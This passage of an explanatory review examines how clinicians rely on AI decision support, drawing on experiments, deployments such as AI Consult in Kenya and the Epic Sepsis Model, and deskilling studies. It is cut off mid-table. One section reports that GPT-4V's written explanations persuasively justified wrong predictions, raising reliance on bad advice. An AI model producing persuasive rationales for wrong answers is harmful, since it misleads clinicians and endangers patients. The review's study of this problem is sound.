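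Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists correctly read more than twice as many of the wrongly labelled images as the inexperienced ones did, and two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues also found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, participants with more than 10 years' experience lost more trust when a recommendation was wrong, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory. Still, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images, and the NHS readers missed almost half of what they had detected unaided.

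The same resistance can be harmful when the AI is right. In the Barrett's study, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake in response to a right suggestion, while experts were more likely to abandon a diagnosis that had been right. Medical Economics reports that the tendency to distrust and override algorithms is strongest among highly trained people, including physicians.

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI, whether tested separately or together. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not reliably gain more either.

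That last result depends on avoiding a statistical error. Suppose a radiologist misjudges an X-ray by chance, perhaps because she was distracted. She will probably do better on the same X-ray next time, with or without AI. If researchers use that X-ray to measure both her skill and her improvement, she will look like a weak reader whom the AI helped. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false link between skill and improvement. Other studies that report larger gains for weaker clinicians may have made this mistake.

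The AI's accuracy did matter. Radiologists gained less when its errors were larger, both overall and for half of the conditions. A hospital could therefore learn more about such a tool's likely effect by testing its accuracy on local patients than by looking at how senior its users will be.

### Whether stated trust predicts good decisions

Clinicians' attitudes are better at predicting how often they agree with an AI than whether they agree when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists with more trust in technology agreed with the AI more often. The extra agreement helps patients only if it is mostly with correct advice.

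People can also distrust a source and follow it anyway, as Dr Rao did with her sepsis alert. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not affect their diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists would have found scepticism towards AI and might have worried needlessly that it was affecting their diagnoses.

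Ratings of individual recommendations are more informative than general attitudes. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right. Participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on average than right ones. The drop was clearest at the fifth vignette, where the AI gave its first wrong recommendation after four right ones. In one of the two groups, average trust had risen to 5.38 and then fell to 3.56. The advice evidently looked wrong in some way, but 16 of the 34 participants in that group still accepted it.

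Some of them may have doubted the advice but had no better answer. The averages could also hide a simpler pattern, in which the people whose trust fell rejected the advice and the others accepted it. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether individuals' trust ratings predicted their decisions. Some connection would be almost inevitable, because one of the three items in the trust score was how likely the person was to act on the recommendation.

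Participants who trusted AI more before the experiment did not clearly rate its recommendations higher, and were not detectably better or worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants who said beforehand that they wanted to use AI in their work did rate its recommendations higher, but they were not detectably better at telling the two apart either. Many satisfaction questionnaires measure something close to this desire to use a tool.

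Trust can also change how sure a doctor feels without changing her answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave their reasons. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The extra confidence may make a resident less likely to ask a senior colleague for a second look.

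Few researchers have measured trust in a way that could answer this question. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on participants' self-reports.

### How far these results apply to practice

The experiments that planted or selected wrong advice used far more of it than clinicians would tolerate from a real product.

| Experiment | Participants | Cases with wrong advice | Source of the advice |
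|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | 2 of 8 (25%) | Human experts, some of it labelled as AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 (30%) | Simulated AI |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 mammogram readers | 28 of 60 (47%) | Commercial AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 (50%), for half of the physicians | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 (52%) | Language model with planted errors |

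A high error rate makes the overall harm look larger. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment would have rated about 62% of images correctly with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and about 77% with one that was wrong 5% of the time, if they had responded to each suggestion in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the high error rate and the simulated AI as reasons not to apply the mammography figures directly to clinical practice.

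But clinicians might not respond in the same way. People who often see errors have reason to become suspicious, particularly if they learn after each case whether the advice was right, as in the nurses' pilot. A radiologist who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who has just seen three bad ones. The experiments probably overstate how often clinicians make mistakes because of AI, but they could understate the risk that a clinician misses any single AI error.

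Rare errors still matter when a tool reads many images. Suppose 100,000 women attend breast screening and the AI misses 100 cancers. If readers found these cancers at the rates in the NHS experiment, they would find 71 without AI and 39 with it, so the AI would cause them to miss 32 more. A health service would have to weigh those missed cancers against the cancers the AI helped readers find. An experiment that uses specially selected images cannot estimate how many that would be.

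Written cases differ from practice in other ways. A doctor reading a vignette can't examine the patient, repeat a blood test or come back in an hour, and any of these might expose a wrong suggestion. She also doesn't have other patients waiting or have to worry about harming this one. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' decisions changed over time. Twelve used simulated AI. Most of the 45 concerned diagnosis, usually from images, so they provide less evidence on prescribing or conversations with a chatbot.

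Evidence of how clinicians behave with real patients is limited and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their judgement, so the tool did not change patients' outcomes.

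In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. They take this as evidence that physicians did not directly copy the chatbot's assessments, but it could also mean that physicians made little use of them.

The age of the models affects some of these results more than others. GPT-4's lead over physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues dates from 2024, and a newer model might have a larger lead or be easier to question. The effect of a planted error depends less on which model supposedly made it. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot because the rest of the answer is good. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026)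 planted errors in recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and tested whether warnings about its accuracy would help 72 trained physicians catch them.

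## What helps clinicians match their trust to a tool's reliability?

Telling clinicians to distrust an AI would probably make them reject more of its wrong advice, but they would then reject more of its right advice too. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and clinicians accept 90% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. If a warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points, they will accept one fewer wrong answer and nine fewer right ones. A useful method has to reduce over-reliance without much reducing the use of right advice.

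### Explanations of the AI's answer

An explanation is supposed to show when an AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. Many AI tools that read medical images offer a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia and the heat map highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor should be suspicious.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that over-diagnosed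 pneumonia in patients aged 80 or more. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. The table shows how much accuracy changed from 73.0%, the level without AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions, and even that could have been due to chance. Most participants did not know beforehand that a model could be biased in this way, so they may not have been looking for signs of it.

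Written explanations might be easier to judge than the coloured patches of a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared the two. Participants saw photographs of skin with an AI's prediction and its confidence level. Some saw only these, while others also got a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images.

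In one experiment, 623 laypeople decided whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI classified 10 of them correctly.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
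| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more but didn't help them tell its good advice from its bad. They produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 points to the loss. They did more good than harm overall because the AI was usually right, but this would have reversed if its accuracy had fallen below about 58%.

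Much of this happened because GPT-4V had to justify another model's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, and a layperson cannot judge how much that matters.

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* concludes that clinicians did best with the prediction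 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues found that written explanations did not mislead experienced physicians as they had misled laypeople, and that these physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. This is encouraging, but the physicians started with only one right answer in nine, so wrong advice could turn few right answers into wrong ones. Persuasive mistakes could do this much more often to a dermatologist who is usually right without help.

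The physicians also failed to use some of the AI's correct advice. With AI, their three diagnoses included the right one in about 60% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. DHInsights reports that written explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. That could help patients even if the diagnoses stay the same, because a doctor who recognizes that she may be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist.

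Explanations seem to work best when users can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. The group with explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates in the experiment.

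Some medical explanations are easy to check, like explanations of LSAT questions, which contain everything a reader needs to test the argument. If a tool says that a patient's potassium is 6.1, a doctor can look that up in seconds. She can't look up whether the texture of a lesion suggests cancer, and a photograph of a mole doesn't contain everything she needs to test that claim.

Explanations can also increase people's reliance on an AI without improving their average accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found this in a study that was not specific to clinicians. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues found that explanations in clinical decision support could cause over-reliance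 even when users considered them easier to understand.

Dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when its explanations used terms like their own. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports a gain in accuracy. But overall accuracy can rise just because people follow a good AI more often, as the laypeople did.

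### Asking clinicians to judge the AI

One method is to ask clinicians, case by case, whether they think the AI is right. This is meant to make them assess the advice before they use it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan.

The physicians all read the same 20 cases, based on real patients' answers to AI Monshin, a program that questions people in the waiting room and lists ten possible diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis in half the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they believed the right diagnosis was on the list.

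Physicians who had to answer the question did no better than the others. They got 41.5% of the cases right, compared with 46%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the study may have been too small to detect a benefit, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Asking physicians whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis failed, and their answers suggest why. When the diagnosis was there, they said so in 87 of 100 judgements, but when it was missing, they still said it was there in 64 of 100. Nobody had told them how often the lists were right, so they had little to go on except how plausible each list looked. At the end, the typical estimate of the AI's accuracy was 72.5% among physicians who had answered the question and 45% among the others. The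 question may even have increased their trust, though this difference could also have been due to chance.

Physicians who judged the tool's list of possible diagnoses correctly got the diagnosis right in 54.5% of cases, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that better calibration could improve diagnosis. It is at least as likely that getting the diagnosis right improves calibration, because a physician who has already worked out the diagnosis can look for it on the list.

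In its next trial, one research team plans to tell physicians the AI's accuracy beforehand and to use software that warns them when they trust the AI too much or too little. The team cites a drone simulation in which warnings about excessive trust improved people's performance. But software that can detect an unreliable answer could also label the answer as uncertain or withhold it.

### Confidence scores and withheld predictions

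A confidence score is an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right about a particular patient. The score has to be accurate, meaning that about 70% of answers scored at 70% should be right. If it is, the clinician can accept high-scoring answers quickly and spend her time on the others.

People may rely too much on a high confidence score. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an online experiment on breast cancer detection with 28 health professionals. High scores raised their trust but led them to over-rely on the AI and diagnose less accurately, while low scores made them slower and more cautious. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities got 47.0% of the questions right, no better than those who saw only its answer.

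*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped laypeople adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their final decisions more accurate. This can happen when the user knows nothing that the AI doesn't. A doctor who learns that the AI is 55% sure can do better than the AI only if she has another way to reach the answer, such as examining the patient.

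A stricter approach is to withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong and tell the clinician that the AI has no answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed and treated simulated hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI, fell to 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and recovered to 64% when the system withheld those predictions. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

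Withholding predictions also changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. When the system showed that it had no prediction, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as a missing alert can reassure a doctor. A message such as "the AI could not assess this patient" might therefore need to add that this does not indicate whether the patient is ill.

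A real system also has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose a tool makes 15 errors in 100 predictions and withholds the 20 with the lowest confidence, 10 of which are wrong. Clinicians then see 80 predictions with five errors, so the accuracy of what they see rises from 85% to about 94%. But they also lose 10 correct predictions, and the five errors they still see have fairly high confidence.

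### An interface built for checking

Several Chinese hospitals use AICare, a decision-support system designed to let clinicians check how it reaches its predictions. It estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. The screen shows this risk as a curve over the patient's past visits. Clinicians can point to any visit to see the test results behind the estimate, search a ranked list of risk factors and read a summary written by a language model.

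In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 participants, including specialists, nurses and trainees. Each participant assessed five patients using AICare and five using an ordinary summary of the patient's record.

In screen recordings of 12 of the clinicians, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones, and moved between past and current data about four times as often. Senior clinicians took slightly longer per case with AICare than without it (132 seconds compared with 114), while juniors were faster with it (75 seconds compared with 111), but neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts challenged the AI's reasoning, while novices used it to help organise their own.

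Only three of the 12 clinicians were juniors, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Frequent checking helps only if it catches errors. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included patients for whom AICare was wrong, but they do not report clinicians' performance on those patients separately, so we cannot tell whether the interface reduced over-reliance.

Eight clinicians at one hospital made 40 assessments with AICare and 40 without it, and got 29 right with it and 25 without. Seniors were right in 20 of 25 assessments with AICare and 14 of 25 without it, while juniors were right in nine of 15 with it and 11 of 15 without. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the juniors' decline amounts to two patients. It is also unclear who counted as junior, because the paper defines juniors as having five years' experience or less but lists only one such person at that hospital.

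Across all 16 participants, confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues worry that novices could come to accept the risk curve without question.

Interviews with clinicians who used AICare suggest that showing a tool's reasoning can expose its mistakes. One chief physician noticed that the written summary had flagged a digestive disease although the patient's record showed none, and said that doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. Other clinicians found the charts cluttered. AICare scored an average of 63.9 on the System Usability Scale, so a hospital that required at least 68 would have rejected it, even though the interface encouraged senior staff to check its conclusions.

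### Agentic AI that shows its sources

Agentic AI can use outside tools while it works on a question, for example by searching the medical literature or running a clinical calculator. A doctor who can see these steps can check the guideline the AI found instead of relying on its answer alone. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, claim that this makes physicians trust the AI more.

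Three physicians reviewed answers to 315 exam-style cases with images, without knowing which model had produced each answer. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. They ranked its final answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o.

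Yan and colleagues studied the models' own errors rather than planting wrong advice. The agentic version was right in 110 of the 315 cases. Physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers first (23.9%), which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. Physicians also ranked first 67 of the 245 wrong answers from o3 without tools (27.4%).

These rates do not show how often physicians would follow wrong advice. The physicians were not treating patients or revising their own diagnoses. They had to rank one of the three answers first even if all were wrong, and ranking at random would put each answer first a third of the time.

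Physicians may also have preferred the agentic version mainly because they recognised that its answers were better, rather than because they could see its sources. It was right in 110 cases, compared with 70 for o3 without tools, and physicians ranked 105 of its 110 right answers first. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing physicians identical answers, some of them wrong, with and without the record of the AI's searches.

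A cited source protects patients only if someone reads it and the AI has applied it correctly. Physicians rejected the agentic version's reasoning in 50 cases, 15 of them because it had misapplied evidence it had found.

### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A doctor who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may look for signs that support it. If she commits to a diagnosis first, she can compare the two and look again if they differ. Having people decide first was one of the designs that reduced over-reliance in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

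Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see an AI's suggestion for diagnosing a skin image. Some participants gave a diagnosis, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Others saw the suggestion from the start and later reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Both groups had two attempts, so any difference would not be due to one group having spent more effort. When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first, even though the physicians seemed to resist misleading explanations.

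(The AICare study also had an "AI-first" group, but its members simply used AICare for their first five patients and worked without it for the next five. Their trust in the system was almost identical to the other group's, which says nothing about the order of work within a case.)

A doctor who writes down a wrong diagnosis before seeing the AI's may defend it against a correct suggestion. Working in this order also takes time, and it doesn't suit every tool. Dr Rao can't assess every patient on her ward before the sepsis alert flags some of them, and a doctor who wrote her own note before reading the AI scribe's draft would save no time. The method best suits image readers and diagnostic chatbots, because the clinician can form a view from the same information as the AI.

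### Training with the tool's failures

General training in AI offers limited protection against a tool's errors, since the physicians in Pakistan who did worse when ChatGPT's output contained planted errors had all completed such training. Training on the failures of a particular tool might work better, because clinicians would know where to look for errors.

Suppose an AI tool reads 95% of ordinary X-rays correctly, but only 60% of those from portable scanners. It will make 45 errors in 900 ordinary X-rays and 40 errors in 100 portable ones. A radiologist who knows this can double-check the portable X-rays, which are a tenth of the images but account for almost half of the errors. A general warning that the AI sometimes makes mistakes would not help her choose which images to recheck.

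The best evidence that experiencing a tool's failures in training changes behaviour comes from outside medicine. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though not all of it. The training reduced complacency but did not guarantee that they would catch a wrong diagnosis.

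The order in which people see a tool's successes and failures also affects how much they rely on it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first made more errors by following it, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Training clinicians only on a tool's failures could therefore lead them to rely on it too little, especially if it is usually right. Clinicians probably need to practise on a mixture of right and wrong advice, learn the correct answer after each case, and repeat the exercise when an update changes the tool's weak points.

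### Changes in behaviour and changes in stated trust

Withholding unreliable predictions and having clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the tool's advice have the strongest evidence for reducing harm from wrong advice. Both did so in experiments with clinicians. However, withholding predictions led to more missed diagnoses, and judging first may make people stick with their own mistakes. Showing people a tool's failures during training changed how much they checked it, but the experiment was small and included no clinicians.

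Explanations also change behaviour, often by making people follow the AI more, whether it is right or wrong. They are more promising when clinicians can quickly check each claim against the record. The prompt at Dokkyo did not improve the physicians' diagnoses, and the study did not detect any improvement in their estimate of the AI's accuracy.

The clearest benefits of AICare were that clinicians felt more confident and felt their workload was lighter, while the agentic AI study measured only which answers physicians preferred. Both tools may make clinicians safer, but a hospital that chose between methods by asking staff how much they trusted the AI would favour these two over a system that sometimes refuses to answer.

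## How can safe use be checked in routine care?

After a hospital has chosen a tool and trained its staff, it still has to check whether they use it safely on real patients. Researchers have checked two tools unusually thoroughly: AI Consult, a language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics, and the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that runs in hundreds of US hospitals.

### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

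Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and works without a doctor. Each time the officer finishes a part of her notes, the AI Consult tool sends them to GPT-4o and shows her a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice she can open. Red opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she still makes the decision.

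*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics to get AI Consult, which left 57 with it and 49 without. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

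The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors when officers had the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first month was a settling-in period. Over the next seven weeks, Penda encouraged officers to act on the alerts.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
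| Ordering tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so the physicians still found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits where officers had the tool. The physicians also often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

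The physicians judged the officers' notes, not the patients themselves. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes about the same care.

### How Penda got officers to act on alerts

AI Consult also ran silently for officers without access to it, recording the alerts they would have seen. This showed that, in the first month, officers who saw the red alerts left them unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who could not see them.

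Penda sped up the software, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

A falling rate is a good sign only if the alerts are right, because an officer can also clear a red alert by following bad advice. Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound before it began pressing officers to act on them. A hospital that ranked its clinicians this way without first reviewing the alerts could train them to over-rely on the tool.

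All 36 officers who answered a survey (63% of those with AI Consult) said the tool improved the quality of their care, and its net promoter score was 78. Officers gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of the outputs they rated, but they rated only one in eight.

The evidence from patients was less clear. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patient satisfaction may therefore be as poor a guide to safety as clinician satisfaction.

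Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose officers had AI Consult. Reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant with low oxygen levels who died early in the rollout. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but the software did not display alerts reliably at that time, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

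### The randomised trial that followed

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool again in a trial designed around patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

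Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but expecting an effect that large was probably unrealistic.

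The trial also added no incentives for officers to follow the advice. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They then judged whether officers had been right to follow or reject the advice.

| What the officer did | Cases | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 | 487 |
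| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

By this count, under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. The physicians considered only 18 of the 232 outright rejections justified. They may have been too harsh, since they were reading a record, without the patient present or other patients waiting. But if they were right, the trial measured the effect of a tool whose good advice officers often ignored.

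A tool can help some patients even if a trial finds no overall benefit. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find a heart defect in an infant, which she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Even several such cases would barely change an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

It is less clear that the trial showed the tool to be safe, although its abstract and a press release, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), both say it did. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to AI Consult. But in their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.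 Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2021

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time University of Michigan researchers published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in 2021. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

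Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests elsewhere with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital could not rely on another hospital's results.

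One likely weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so she learns little from an alert that depends on her order.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version learns from each hospital's own patients and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Clinicians received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently. For the second row of the table, the researchers set each version's cutoff to detect 60% of the sepsis cases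 in the analysis.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The cutoff needed to detect 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. If the hospital that needed 14 had copied the cutoff of 37 from another system, it would have missed many more cases.

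Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance, because the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have flagged only about 42% of all sepsis patients there in time.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues also tested the model and not its users, so a hospital would have to measure separately whether someone like Dr Rao treats a false alarm or misses a patient who triggers no alert.

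### Detection without AI after months of using it

A tool can also affect safety when it is switched off, if clinicians have lost the habit of working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it.

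The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, and patients or workloads could have changed between them. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the earlier 28.4%. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. A stronger study would include doctors who never got the AI, to show whether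 their detection fell too.

Evidence from Penda, also indirect, suggests that using the tool may build skill rather than erode it. Among officers with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the notes produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among officers without it. Korom and colleagues think officers were learning to avoid common mistakes, but they could also have been learning what to write to avoid red alerts. Nobody tested how the officers did once the tool was removed, and Agweyu and colleagues still list loss of skill as a concern that needs research.

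### Checks a hospital can run, and what they miss

Both tools show why a hospital needs several kinds of check. The sample sizes in the table come from studies described here or earlier.

| Check | What it measures | What it misses | Sample size in one study |
|---|---|---|---|
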